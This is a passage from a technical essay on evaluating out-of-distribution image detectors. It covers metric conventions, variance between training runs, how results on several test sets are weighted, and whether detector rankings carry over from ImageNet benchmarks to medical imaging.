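| AUROC | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images | 46.5% | 80.1% |
| ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images | 60.8% | 46.3% |

A is better for an operator who needs few false alarms, and B is better for one who needs to catch nearly every OOD image, but neither operator could tell this from the AUROC.

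FPR@95 describes a single threshold instead of averaging over many, and the 95% is a convention. In the toy test from the first section, with 20 ID and 5 OOD images, the detector accepts 40% of the OOD images when it must accept 95% of the ID images. That share rises to 80% if it must accept all the ID images and falls to 20% if it must accept only 80% of them. A paper about a particular use should therefore report the FPR at an ID acceptance rate that suits that use.

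### AUPR at 1:1 and 1:100

AUPR changes with the ratio of OOD to ID images because precision does. If a share π of the images are OOD, and the detector flags a share r of the OOD images and a share f of the ID images, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The next table applies this formula to the toy test at two ratios of OOD to ID images. Each row uses the highest threshold that still catches the OOD image with the given score.

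| Score of the OOD image | OOD images caught | ID images flagged | Precision at 1:1 | Precision at 1:100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 62 | 40% | 5% | 88.9% | 7.4% |
| 50 | 60% | 5% | 92.3% | 10.7% |
| 35 | 80% | 15% | 84.2% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 100% | 35% | 74.1% | 2.8% |

A common way to compute AUPR is to average the precision over these rows. This gives 87.9% at 1:1 and 25.2% at 1:100, while AUROC stays at 88% and FPR@95 at 40%. Users of the same detector would have very different experiences at the two ratios. With 100 OOD and 10,000 ID images, the threshold in the middle row catches 60 OOD images and raises 500 false alarms, so only about one in nine flagged images is OOD.

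This makes AUPR useful when the test has the same ratio of ID to OOD images as the system in use. In most benchmarks, the sizes of the datasets determine the ratio. OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark has 45,000 ID images and pairs them with 49,000 images from SSB-hard or 5,879 from NINCO. With OOD as the positive class, a detector that guesses at random would have an AUPR of 52% on SSB-hard and 12% on NINCO, so the two AUPRs aren't comparable.

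A detector can have a high AUPR and still be worse than guessing. The documentation of PyTorch-OOD lists MSP on ImageNet-O with an AUROC of 28.64% and AUPRs of 2.52% with OOD as the positive class and 94.85% with ID as the positive class. Guessing would give slightly higher AUPRs, about 4% and 96%, because ImageNet-O has 2,000 images and the ImageNet validation set has 50,000.

That table also confusingly lists 2.52% under "AUPR-IN". In most papers, that label means that ID is the positive class, but a figure that low only makes sense if OOD is. An older version of PyTorch-OOD did use "AUPR-IN" for OOD as the positive class and "AUPR-OUT" for ID, but the code has since swapped them. A paper that reports AUPR should state in words which class is positive and how many ID and OOD images the test has.

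### Should a wide gap between scores count?

All three metrics depend only on the order of the scores. Two more of the imaginary detectors have an AUROC of 100%, but one puts ID and OOD images at opposite ends of the scale, while the other leaves only a narrow gap between them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues prefer the first, because a threshold almost anywhere on the scale would work, and because OOD images in use will be more varied than those in the test. They propose a metric that rewards the gap, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC):

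AUTC = (AUFPR + AUFNR) / 2

AUFPR is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. AUFNR is the share of OOD images that it misses, averaged in the same way. A lower AUTC is better, and a detector that can't separate the two groups gets 50%. The detector with the wide gap has an AUTC of 5.2%, and the one with the narrow gap has 42.7%.

For scores between 0 and 1, the formula simplifies. The average share of flagged ID images equals the mean ID score, and the average share of missed OOD images equals one minus the mean OOD score, so

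AUTC = ½ (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score)

AUTC therefore doesn't measure how the scores spread around the two means. Detectors A and B have almost the same AUTC, 32.4% and 31.9%, even though B accepts far more OOD images at the usual threshold.

AUTC also depends on the scale of the scores, and many scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, have no upper limit. According to PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, the library first rescales the scores so that the lowest in the test becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This gives the toy test an AUTC of 30.5%. The detector ranks the OOD image with a score of 81 as the most suspicious. If that score were 801 instead, the ranking would stay the same, but AUTC would worsen to 39.0% because the rescaling would squeeze all the other scores together.

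Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that transforming the scores changes AUTC, that AUTC weights both kinds of error equally, and that it conflicts with the aim of making a score match the probability that an image is OOD. AUTC may help in choosing a threshold for one detector, but it's a poor basis for ranking detectors whose scores have different scales.

Their advice about thresholds is easier to adopt. Papers should also report error rates at a fixed threshold, choose that threshold on ID data or a separate OOD validation set, and use it for all OOD test sets. A deployed system has one threshold and can't adjust it to each kind of unknown image.

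### The two meanings of FPR@95

A false positive rate depends on which class is "positive", and papers disagree about that. These are the two versions, with their values for the toy test:

| Positive class | Threshold | FPR@95 counts | Toy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | Accepts 95% of ID images | OOD images that the detector accepts | 40% |
| OOD | Flags 95% of OOD images | ID images that the detector flags | 35% |

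With OOD as the positive class, the detector has to flag all five OOD images, because flagging four would catch only 80% of them. This lowers the threshold to 20, and seven of the 20 ID images score above it.

The two values are close here, but one can change without the other. Raising one ID score from 46 to 65 doubles the first value to 80%, as the first section showed, but leaves the second at 35%. The choice of version can also reverse a ranking. Detector A beats B by 34 points under the first version but loses by 14 points under the second.

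Rozumnyi and colleagues use the first version for Fi-ImageNet-1k, as does the NINCO paper. Zhang and colleagues state that OOD is the positive class in OpenOOD v1.5. Python libraries also differ, with PyTorch-OOD treating OOD as positive and the detectors library treating ID as positive. Someone who copies an "FPR@95" column from one paper into a table of results from another can therefore end up comparing two different quantities.

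There is no settled convention for which class to treat as positive. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper that introduced MSP as a precedent for treating OOD as positive, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list the same paper among those that treat ID as positive, and they also found papers that don't specify the positive class. AUROC avoids this problem because swapping the two classes and negating the scores doesn't change it.

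The version with ID as the positive class is the better default. A developer can set its threshold with ID images alone and use the same threshold for every OOD test set. The other version needs OOD images to set the threshold, so the threshold changes with each test set, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticise. That version is still useful to someone who wants to know how many false alarms would come with catching nearly all OOD images.

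Reporting both rates takes almost no extra work. The example on the code page for the AUTC paper, *beyond AUROC*, prints both for one set of simulated scores, with 23.6% of ID images flagged and 35.4% of OOD images accepted. A column heading such as "OOD accepted at 95% ID accepted" would make clear which rate is reported.

### How much do results change between training runs?

Training a network involves random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of the images, so results vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues measured this variation with three runs per network for CIFAR and ImageNet-200, whereas the first version of OpenOOD used single runs. For most post-hoc detectors on the far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was below 1.5 points of AUROC. OpenGAN, which trains an additional network to recognise OOD images, varied most, with an AUROC of 54.61% ± 15.51. A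 conventional 95% confidence interval for that mean runs from about 16% to 93%, so three runs are too few to tell whether OpenGAN is useless or good.

Much smaller deviations can still make a ranking uncertain. In the same column, five detectors, including MSP and ReAct, score between 90.4% and 91.2%, with standard deviations from 0.4 to 1.4 points. But all five used the same three networks, so the differences between their scores may vary less from network to network than these deviations suggest. Readers could check this if papers published the result of each run.

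Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, found much larger variation when they tested seven detectors, changing one experimental detail at a time. The table gives the largest difference between any single detector's highest and lowest AUROC.

| What changed | Largest AUROC difference | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed, 10 runs | 50.0 points (KNN) | Standard deviation of 0.3 points |
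| Public ResNet implementation, 3 versions | 18.9 points (energy score) | 92.9% to 94.5% |
| Division into training and test images, 10 runs | 22.8 points (MSP) | Standard deviation of 0.5 points |
| Data augmentation, 6 strategies | 64.4 points (energy score) | 83.6% to 94.8% |
| Which 10,000 OOD images to test on, 100 draws | 1.5 points (KNN) | No change |
| Random seed for a text classifier, 8 runs | 35.7 points (MSP) | Standard deviation of 0.1 points |

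The energy score combines all the logits into one number. The text classifier sorted news articles by topic, with science and technology as the unknown topic. The epoch at which training stopped also affected how the detectors ranked. When house numbers from SVHN were the OOD data, the ranking kept changing late in training, although the classifier's accuracy hardly changed.

Classifiers can be equally accurate and still arrange their features differently, because accuracy depends only on which label scores highest. Szyc and colleagues attribute the instability of detectors such as KNN and Mahalanobis to how hard it is to estimate where a class lies in a feature space of about 2,000 dimensions from about 5,000 images per class. Their results for the ten ResNets fit this explanation. Against SVHN, the standard deviation of AUROC was 14.9 points for KNN and only 1.1 for MSP. In the text experiment,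 however, MSP varied the most, so scores based on logits aren't always stable.

Their conclusion that someone could get almost any ranking by choosing the right seed was nearly true for SVHN, where KNN ranked anywhere from first to last. But when one CIFAR dataset served as ID data and the other as OOD data, the same three logit-based detectors took the top three places in the same order in all ten runs.

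It's also unclear how far these swings apply to OpenOOD, where KNN has a standard deviation of only 0.14 points on the far-OOD data for CIFAR-10. That figure is an average over four datasets rather than a result on SVHN alone, and it comes from three runs rather than ten. OpenOOD's ResNet-18 has fewer features than the ResNet-152 that Szyc and colleagues mostly used, and it is more accurate, at 95.1% against 92.7%. A fixed training recipe may remove much of the instability, but then the results apply only to that recipe.

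### Random splits and the Monte Carlo remedy

In benchmarks that split one dataset by class, results also depend on which classes count as known. Open-set recognition researchers typically choose the known classes at random and average results over up to five splits. There are 210 ways to choose six known classes from CIFAR-10, and about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ ways to choose 600 from ImageNet-1K.

In *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) tested whether five splits are enough. They first took five fixed splits of the MNIST digits and trained on each with 100 seeds. The AUROC of MSP varied between splits, as they expected, but it also varied considerably between seeds on the same split.

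They then ran 1,000 random simulations for each of five methods on sets of colour images. They drew five of these results per method, as in an ordinary study, and recorded which method had the highest average. They repeated this 10,000 times. ODIN usually won most often, but temperature scaling and OpenMax, which adds an "other" class to the classifier's output, also had a substantial chance of winning. On Tiny ImageNet, with AUPR as the metric and OOD as the positive class, every method, including plain MSP, won more than 15% of the time.

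These figures probably overstate the risk for a paper that runs all its methods on the same splits and seeds, because Kirchheim and colleagues seem to have drawn the five results for each method independently. When methods share splits, an easy split helps all of them, so part of the random variation cancels out when they are compared.

Their remedy is to treat each simulation as a random draw and estimate the expected score by the Monte Carlo method, which means averaging many draws. Each draw has its own class split, its own division of the images and its own training seed. If the results of n draws have a standard deviation of s, their average has a standard error of

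s / √n

If the standard deviation is 5 points, the standard error is 2.2 points with five draws and 0.5 with 100. The paper can then report an interval instead of only an average.

This takes a lot of compute, because every draw requires a newly trained network. The large experiment took about 113 hours on two A100 GPUs, even with small images and a ResNet-18. For ImageNet-1K, a more practical option is to run all the detectors on several public networks with the same architecture and report the results for each. Averaging over more splits also can't make up for a narrow dataset, because every unknown class still comes from the same source as the known ones.

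### The sampling error of FPR@95

A finite number of OOD images adds an error of its own. Rozumnyi and colleagues derive it for FPR@95 with ID as the positive class. For a fixed threshold, let Zᵢ be 1 if the detector wrongly accepts OOD image i and 0 if it rejects it. FPR@95 is the average of n such values. If each has a probability p of being 1, and the images are independent, the variance of the average is

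Var = p(1 − p) / n

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, where it equals ¼. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it can't exceed

1 / (2√n)

| OOD test set | Images | Largest possible standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned sample of SSB-hard | 208 | 3.47 points |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 1.95 points |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 0.65 points |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 0.23 points |

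For Fi-ImageNet-1k, a 95% confidence interval extends at most 3.9 points either way. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked the formula behind this limit by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the other datasets. The standard deviation between subsets was 1.4 to 1.8 points, which is consistent with the limit. This uncertainty is small compared with the gap of almost 17 points between Fi-ImageNet-1k and the next hardest dataset, but large compared with the 2 or 3 points by which the best detector often beats the runner-up.

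Two detectors tested on the same images can be compared more precisely than this, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores. For example, the best detector's lead of 5.5 points over MSP on Fi-ImageNet-1k with EVA02-L amounts to 36 images. If the two disagreed on 100 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points, and the gain would be convincing. To make this check possible, a paper usually needs to report only one more number, the count of images on which the detectors disagree.

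The formula sets the limit too low for a test set with many similar images. NINCO has about 92 images per class, and a detector tends to accept or reject most images of a class together. In the extreme case, where it accepts or rejects all of them together, NINCO would amount to only 64 independent observations, and the limit would rise from 0.65 to 6.25 points. This matters when estimating how a detector will handle other new classes. The problem is smaller for Fi-ImageNet-1k, because its 655 images cover 522 classes.

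A larger test set also doesn't reduce the variation from training randomness. In experiments by Szyc and colleagues, drawing different OOD images changed AUROC by about a point, while using a different seed could change it by tens of points.

### Accuracy and computing cost

Detection methods that change how the classifier is trained can make it less accurate, and AUROC doesn't show this. In the CIFAR-100 results of Zhang and colleagues, Generalized ODIN's AUROC on far-OOD data is 7.9 points higher than MSP's, but the classifier's accuracy falls from 77.3% to 74.5%. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, CSI gains 1.5 points of AUROC on near-OOD data and loses 3.9 points of accuracy. Readers need both AUROC and accuracy, because whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often unknown images turn up.

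Detectors also differ in how much computation they need for each image. MSP takes one pass through the network. As Kirchheim and colleagues describe, Monte Carlo dropout averages several passes with random parts of the network switched off, and ODIN takes a gradient step to adjust the image. A small gain in AUROC may not justify several times the computing time in a system that has to react quickly. Papers could name their hardware and report the time per image on it for both the detector and MSP.

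### A reporting list

| What to report | Proposal or finding behind it |
|---|---|
| Results for each OOD dataset, with the numbers of ID and OOD images | *OpenOOD* notes that some papers show only the datasets on which their method does well; Zhang and colleagues publish full results in an online table; Rozumnyi and colleagues show how sampling error depends on the number of images |
| Seeds, the result of each training run, and a confidence interval | Szyc and colleagues recommend several runs with intervals; Kirchheim and colleagues show that chance can decide a comparison of five splits |
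| The exact checkpoint, including the implementation, augmentation and stopping epoch | Szyc and colleagues found that each of these can change the ranking |
| The data used to choose the settings, the checkpoint and the threshold | Zhang and colleagues reserve validation data for settings and checkpoints; Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ask for one threshold that doesn't depend on the test sets |
| The classifier's accuracy on ID images | Zhang and colleagues list it beside AUROC, which reveals the losses from some training methods |
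| Computing time per image | Kirchheim and colleagues describe detectors that need extra passes or a gradient step |
| The positive class for FPR@95 and AUPR | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in the literature, and papers that state neither |

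## How should results on several test sets be weighted?

A paper that tests a detector on five or six OOD datasets usually sums up the results in one or two averages. Each average implies a judgement about which unknown images matter most, even if nobody made it on purpose. No weighting suits every user, so a general benchmark does best to fix one in advance and also publish the results for each dataset and class, which lets users apply their own weights.

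### The averages in current use

OpenOOD uses a macro average, which counts each dataset equally, and computes it separately for the near and far groups. *RankOOD* (2025) also separates the two groups. Other papers merge the groups. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses OpenOOD's six OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 but adds a single average over all six, and *Prototype Fusion* (2026) also averages over all OOD datasets by default.

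Merging the near-OOD and far-OOD groups into one average gives more weight to the group with more datasets. For OpenMax on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs of 87.62% on the near group and 89.62% on the far group. The single average in *Exploiting Local Flatness* is 88.95%, closer to the far result, because four of the six datasets are far-OOD. The ImageNet-1K average in *Prototype Fusion* covers the four datasets of the MOS suite and excludes SSB-hard and NINCO. Two of the four consist of scenes, so scenes get half the weight.

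A pooled average counts each image equally. Rozumnyi and colleagues use one when they combine the cleaned samples from eleven test sets, and OpenOOD's full-spectrum benchmarks pool ordinary and covariate-shifted ID images. Bitterwolf and colleagues instead compute FPR@95 for each of NINCO's 64 classes and take the mean, so a class with few photographs counts as much as one with many.

### Two detectors, two winners

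The choice between a macro and a pooled average can determine which detector ranks first. In this invented example, detector A's error rates are close to the lowest that Rozumnyi and colleagues measured on the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| FPR@95 on SSB-hard (49,000 images) | 33% | 30% |
| FPR@95 on NINCO (5,879 images) | 17% | 24% |
| Macro average | 25% | 27% |
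| Pooled average | 31.3% | 29.4% |

The pooled figure for A is

(49,000 × 33% + 5,879 × 17%) / 54,879 = 31.3%

A wins if the datasets count equally, and B wins if the images do, because SSB-hard supplies 89% of the images.

Pooling the test sets weights each one by its size, which depends on how it was built. SSB-hard is larger because its designers took whole classes from ImageNet-21K, while NINCO's designers checked every image by hand. The macro average gives a NINCO image about eight times the weight of an SSB-hard image and a typical NINCO class about 15 times the weight of an SSB-hard class, though nobody has argued that NINCO's classes matter that much more.

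Equal dataset weights are still the better default for this pair. About two-fifths of SSB-hard's images show ID objects, and pooling would make the result depend almost entirely on this dataset, whose labels are less reliable. Pooling reduces sampling error, but only from at most 0.35 points to at most 0.21, if the images are independent.

Readers can convert one average into another if a paper lists the result for each dataset. AUROC and FPR@95 are averages over OOD images, so the pooled value is the mean of the per-dataset values, weighted by the number of OOD images in each dataset. This doesn't work for AUPR, or for the version of FPR@95 that treats OOD as the positive class.

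### What an extra easy dataset does

Suppose the designers add a far-OOD dataset on which A has an FPR@95 of 8% and B has 1%. If all three datasets are combined in a single macro average, A's average drops from 25% to 19.3% and B's from 27% to 18.3%. Both detectors now look much better, and B ranks ahead of A, although neither detector has changed.

This dilution also happens in published results. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) lists a mean FPR@95 of 15.5% over seven OOD datasets for Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10. The detector wrongly accepts 54.4% of the images from CIFAR-100, but less than 0.1% of those from LSUN and from each of two synthetic noise datasets. Without LSUN and the noise datasets, the mean would be 27.1%.

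Separate near and far averages prevent some of this, because adding an easy dataset to the far group doesn't change the near average. But grouping the datasets is also a way of weighting them. For ImageNet-1K, the lowest error rates that Rozumnyi and colleagues measured on EVA02-L average 25.0% on the near datasets and 9.4% on the far ones. Textures, at 21.2%, is in the far group. Moving it to the near group would lower the near average to 23.7% and the far average to 3.5%, because Textures is easier than the average near dataset and harder than the average far one.

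Some studies use more than the usual two groups for ImageNet. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) adds an "extreme" group of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes, and a group of synthetic images. The extra groups make the results easier to interpret as long as their scores stay separate. If all four were averaged equally, half of an ImageNet detector's score would come from digits, clothes and synthetic images.

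Readers often combine the near and far averages anyway, and then the relative weight of the groups matters. These are the AUROCs of two detectors on ImageNet-1K, calculated from the results of Zhang and colleagues:

| | Energy score | ViM |
|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD (2 datasets) | 75.89% | 72.08% |
| Far-OOD (3 datasets) | 89.47% | 92.68% |
| Mean of the two groups | 82.68% | 82.38% |
| Mean of the five datasets | 84.04% | 84.44% |

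The energy score is ahead if the near group gets more than about 46% of the weight. That group gets 50% in the first mean and 40% in the second, so the energy score is ahead only in the first. A claim that one of these detectors is better overall therefore depends on a choice of weights that few readers would notice.

### Every class on one curve

An average can also hide differences between classes within a dataset. A detector that accepts 20% of the images from every class has the same mean error as one that rejects every image from four-fifths of the classes and accepts every image from the rest. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend showing the full distribution over classes. They plot, for each error rate x, the share of NINCO classes on which the detector's FPR@95 is at most x. The area above the curve equals the mean FPR, so the plot also shows the usual average.

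For example, the MaxLogit detector, which uses the largest logit without applying softmax, has a lower mean FPR than MSP on a vision transformer. The curves show that the gain comes mainly from the easier classes, and that the two detectors are about equal on the hard ones. Mahalanobis and ViM improve on MSP across the whole range of classes. For someone who worries about hard classes, either would be a better choice than MaxLogit, even if the means were the same.

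Bitterwolf and colleagues regard consistent gains across most classes as strong evidence of progress, since a detector that suits only a few test sets would be unlikely to produce them. They also ask for the individual results, because a curve doesn't show which class each result belongs to. Their best detector accepts 91% of cat-faced spiders, which it confuses with barn spiders. This error matters a great deal, but only to some users.

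Class results are noisier than dataset results. The standard error for a typical NINCO class can reach 5 points, so the curve can show broad patterns but can't reliably show which of two detectors is better on a single class, such as one kind of spider.

### Pass or fail

For inputs that any good detector should reject, a benchmark can count failed tests instead of averaging error rates, as Bitterwolf and colleagues do in their unit tests with the 10% limit. Errors on such inputs would barely change a mean. If plain single-colour images were a 65th class in NINCO, a 20% error rate on them would add only 0.3 points to the mean FPR.

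One drawback of a limit is that it can pass a detector that accepts 9% and fail one that accepts 11%, although the standard error with 400 images is about 1.5 points. Users can set another limit only if the paper gives the underlying rates.

The number of failures also depends on how the designers divide up the tests. With a pretrained ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis accepts all images in the black, white and grey tests but only 2.8% in the broader single-colour test, which makes three failures and one pass. Putting all plain images into one test would have produced at most one failure, and leaving out black, white and grey would have produced none. Counting failures therefore doesn't remove the weighting problem, though it does stop good results on other tests from cancelling out a serious fault.

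### Judging by the worst result

A benchmark could also rank detectors by their highest error rate on any dataset. Easy datasets can't improve such a score, and nobody has to choose weights. In the first example, B would rank above A because its highest error rate is 30%, while A's is 33%.

But scoring by the worst case gives all the weight to one dataset. On OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark, that would often be SSB-hard, which has the highest known contamination rate. Scoring by the worst class instead of the worst dataset makes this problem worse. Even the best detector on NINCO accepts nearly all the fur seals, so a detector that did slightly better on them could outrank it while doing worse on most other classes. The highest of 64 noisy per-class error rates also tends to be too high by chance.

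An average over the hardest tenth of the classes, about six in NINCO, would be steadier because no single class would decide the result. It would still reward detectors for handling hard images. The classes should be the same for every detector.

### Why mean ranks depend on the competition

Averaging AUROC gives a one-point gain the same weight on an easy dataset as on a hard one. Ranks avoid this by recording only which detector did better. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* uses ranks because some of its metrics have very different scales on different datasets.

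Unfortunately, a detector's rank depends on which other detectors are in the table. Suppose detector A beats detector B on three of five datasets, and someone then adds detector C, which is worse than B on all five.

| | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| Order on datasets 1–3 | A, B | A, B, C |
| Order on datasets 4–5 | B, A | B, C, A |
| Mean rank of A | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mean rank of B | 1.6 | 1.6 |

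A lower mean rank is better, so A leads before C is added and B leads afterwards. The results of A and B don't change, and C never beats B. The order changes only because C falls between A and B on the two datasets where B wins.

This can happen without any intent to cheat. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) describes a researcher who compares a new method and several weaker variants of it with one older method. The older method may rank far down on test sets where the new method wins, because the variants can beat it too, while the new method still ranks second where it loses. The variants therefore exaggerate the new method's lead. Papers on OOD detectors often include such variants to show which parts of a method help, so researchers should exclude the variants when computing mean ranks.

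Significance tests based on mean ranks have the same fault. Benavoli and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 54 datasets, testing one pair alongside every possible choice of two others. The difference between the pair was significant in seven of the ten cases, even though the pair's data were the same each time. They recommend tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared, such as the sign test, which counts wins, or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the size of the differences.

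*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) applies the Wilcoxon test to each pair of six detectors over 54 scenarios, which combine 27 OOD datasets with two networks. Adding a seventh detector would not change the existing comparisons. But the scenarios still count equally, so the choice of datasets matters as much as it does for an average. Scenarios that share a dataset or a network also aren't independent.

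*A Systematic Analysis* instead reports groups of detectors that are not significantly different from the winner in a rank-based test. The ranks are computed over the whole pool of detectors, so the objection of Benavoli and colleagues also applies. But reporting a group of near-equals is more honest than naming a winner that leads by 0.1 of a rank.

### Does the trade-off between diversity and stability apply?

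Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a benchmark as an election in which tasks vote on models. They distinguish benchmarks that average scores from those that combine ranks. For the second kind, they use Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from the theory of voting. With at least three tasks and three models, and if any combination of rankings can occur, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

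- No single task always dictates the result.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the benchmark.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

Mean ranks violate the last condition, as in the example with detector C. The theorem doesn't cover average scores, which OpenOOD and most OOD detection papers use.

Zhang and Hardt measured each benchmark's diversity, meaning how much model rankings differ between its tasks, and its sensitivity, meaning how far the overall ranking can move after changes that leave the ranking within each task the same. The two were strongly correlated across seven language and vision benchmarks that average scores (0.96 by their main measure). Across eleven rank-based benchmarks, where the change was adding other models, the correlation was 0.61. They conclude that there is a trade-off between diversity and stability.

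The change they applied to score averages was to replace some of each task's labels with random ones. If task j keeps a share αⱼ of its labels, and model i originally scores sᵢⱼ on it, the new total is

Σⱼ (αⱼ sᵢⱼ + (1 − αⱼ) pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the score on randomly labelled examples. The pⱼ terms are the same for every model, so they can't affect the order. What remains is a weighted sum of the original scores with weights αⱼ. The experiment therefore measures how much someone could change the ranking by reweighting the tasks. The shares could go down to 1% or less, and an algorithm searched for the most disruptive combination. High sensitivity means that some extreme weighting changes the ranking a lot, which is weaker than saying that reasonable weightings disagree.

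Zhang and Hardt didn't test any OOD detection benchmark, so their correlation may not hold for one. But the same mechanism applies. Reweighting can change the order of two detectors only if each does better on some of the test sets. When the researchers divided ImageNet's classes at random into 20 tasks, classifiers ranked similarly across the tasks and the overall ranking was very stable. Detector rankings differ much more between OpenOOD's near and far groups for ImageNet-1K, which is why reweighting can reverse the order of the energy score and ViM. But ASH has the highest AUROC of the post-hoc detectors on both groups, so it stays first however one weights the two averages.

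If detectors have different strengths, an unstable overall ranking is an accurate result, so designers shouldn't choose similar test sets just to keep the ranking stable. A benchmark with only far-OOD data, for example, might rank detectors very consistently without measuring near-OOD detection.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) look for cases where a stable ranking is possible. They compare every pair of models and rank higher the one that does better on more metrics. The same method works with datasets in place of metrics. In the example with detector C, A beats B by three datasets to two whether or not C is included.

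Majority votes can go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Gordienko and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain conditions, for instance if the number of voters is odd and the models can be placed on a single scale where each voter has a favourite point and likes models less the further they are from it on either side. When the votes go in a circle, they recommend looking for a model that beats every other and, if there is none, reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from the OpenML collection, 40 gave a consistent ranking, 21 more had a single winner and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

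For OOD detection, a shortlist would be a sensible alternative to a forced ranking. But majority voting doesn't account for how large the differences between detectors are. A detector that wins on three datasets by 0.1 points and loses on two by 20 would win the vote, though few users would want it.

### Weights from frequency and cost

Someone who is choosing a detector for a particular system has a better basis for the weights. If qⱼ is the expected share of inputs that are unknowns of kind j, cⱼ is the cost of accepting one, and bⱼ is the share of them that the detector accepts, the expected cost per input is

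Σⱼ qⱼ cⱼ bⱼ

False alarms also do harm, but two detectors that both accept 95% of ID images produce equally many, so false alarms don't affect the comparison.

Suppose an operator expects 100 unfamiliar objects and 10 black frames from a failing camera in every 10,000 images. Accepting an unfamiliar object does 1 unit of harm, and accepting a black frame does 50 because the fault goes unnoticed.

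| | Detector P | Detector Q |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects accepted | 10% | 40% |
| Black frames accepted | 20% | 0% |
| Macro average | 15% | 20% |
| Pooled average | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| Cost per 10,000 images | 110 | 40 |

P does better on both averages, but Q costs the operator much less. P would be cheaper only if a missed black frame cost less than 15 times as much as a missed object.

The frequencies are hard to estimate. Bitterwolf and colleagues doubt that one can usually model the true distribution of unknown inputs, or even that it meaningfully exists. The costs may be easier to estimate, and the operator only needs to know both well enough to tell which side of the break-even point the system is on. A general leaderboard has no operator to supply these estimates, so its designers would have to invent an application to use such weights.

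### One fixed weighting or all the components?

The main argument for a fixed weighting is that it stops researchers from choosing the weights after seeing the results. If they could, most new detectors would be best under some weighting, and papers would be hard to compare. A leaderboard also needs some way to order its entries. But a fixed average that doesn't match a user's needs can rank the wrong detector first, and it gives researchers a reason to focus on whichever datasets count most.

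Publishing all the components lets users correct for this and lets reviewers see whether one easy dataset is responsible for a gain. Authors can still report selectively by highlighting the columns in which their method wins, though, and readers faced with 64 class results will probably look for an average anyway.

The two options work well together. OpenOOD's separate near and far averages are reasonable fixed headline scores, provided papers all use the same datasets in each group. The results for each dataset and class should go in a file so that users can reweight them, with failed unit tests listed separately. When two detectors each score higher on one group, the paper should give the weight at which their order changes rather than declare an overall winner.

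## Do results on standard image benchmarks carry over to other uses?

Detector rankings mostly don't carry over from standard image benchmarks to other uses. The order changes on ICONIC-444's photographs of food and on the camera-trap images in Wilds-FS-X, and it partly reverses on medical images. Some rules for building a benchmark do carry over.

### Three medical benchmarks

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on three medical benchmarks built from 14 datasets. It extended OpenOOD's code and kept most of its metrics.

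| | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's task | Finding dividing cells in tissue slides | Naming instruments in gallbladder surgery | Telling Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing in brain MRI |
| Covariate-shifted | Other scanners | Surgical smoke | Another scanner; another type of MRI |
| Near-OOD | Other cancers, some of them in dogs | Other instruments, including robotic ones used on pigs | Strokes; brain tumours; CT scans |
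| Far-OOD | Cervical and breast cells with other stains | Bowel polyps; eye surgery | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

OpenOOD's full-spectrum benchmarks require a detector to accept covariate-shifted images, whereas Gutbrod and colleagues test whether a detector can separate them from in-distribution images. They argue that medical training data are often too scarce for a classifier to generalise well, so a hospital benefits from a warning about a new scanner.

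The second difference is that Gutbrod and colleagues put the CT scans in the near-OOD group, because nobody could expect a classifier trained on MRI to read them reliably. OpenOOD's rule would make them covariate-shifted, since they show the same patients as the MRI scans and have the same labels. Putting them in the near-OOD group is sensible, but it relies on the designers' judgement. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on each of the datasets would be a firmer basis for grouping them.

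The table compares near-OOD AUROCs, averaged over the three medical benchmarks, with those on ImageNet-1K. (Some ImageNet-1K values differ slightly from those of Zhang and colleagues.)

| Detector | Medical average | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| ViM | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Residual | 79.8% | 48.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| KNN | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| SCALE | 59.7% | 81.4% |
| ASH | 57.6% | 79.6% |
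| MSP | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Energy score | 48.8% | 76.4% |

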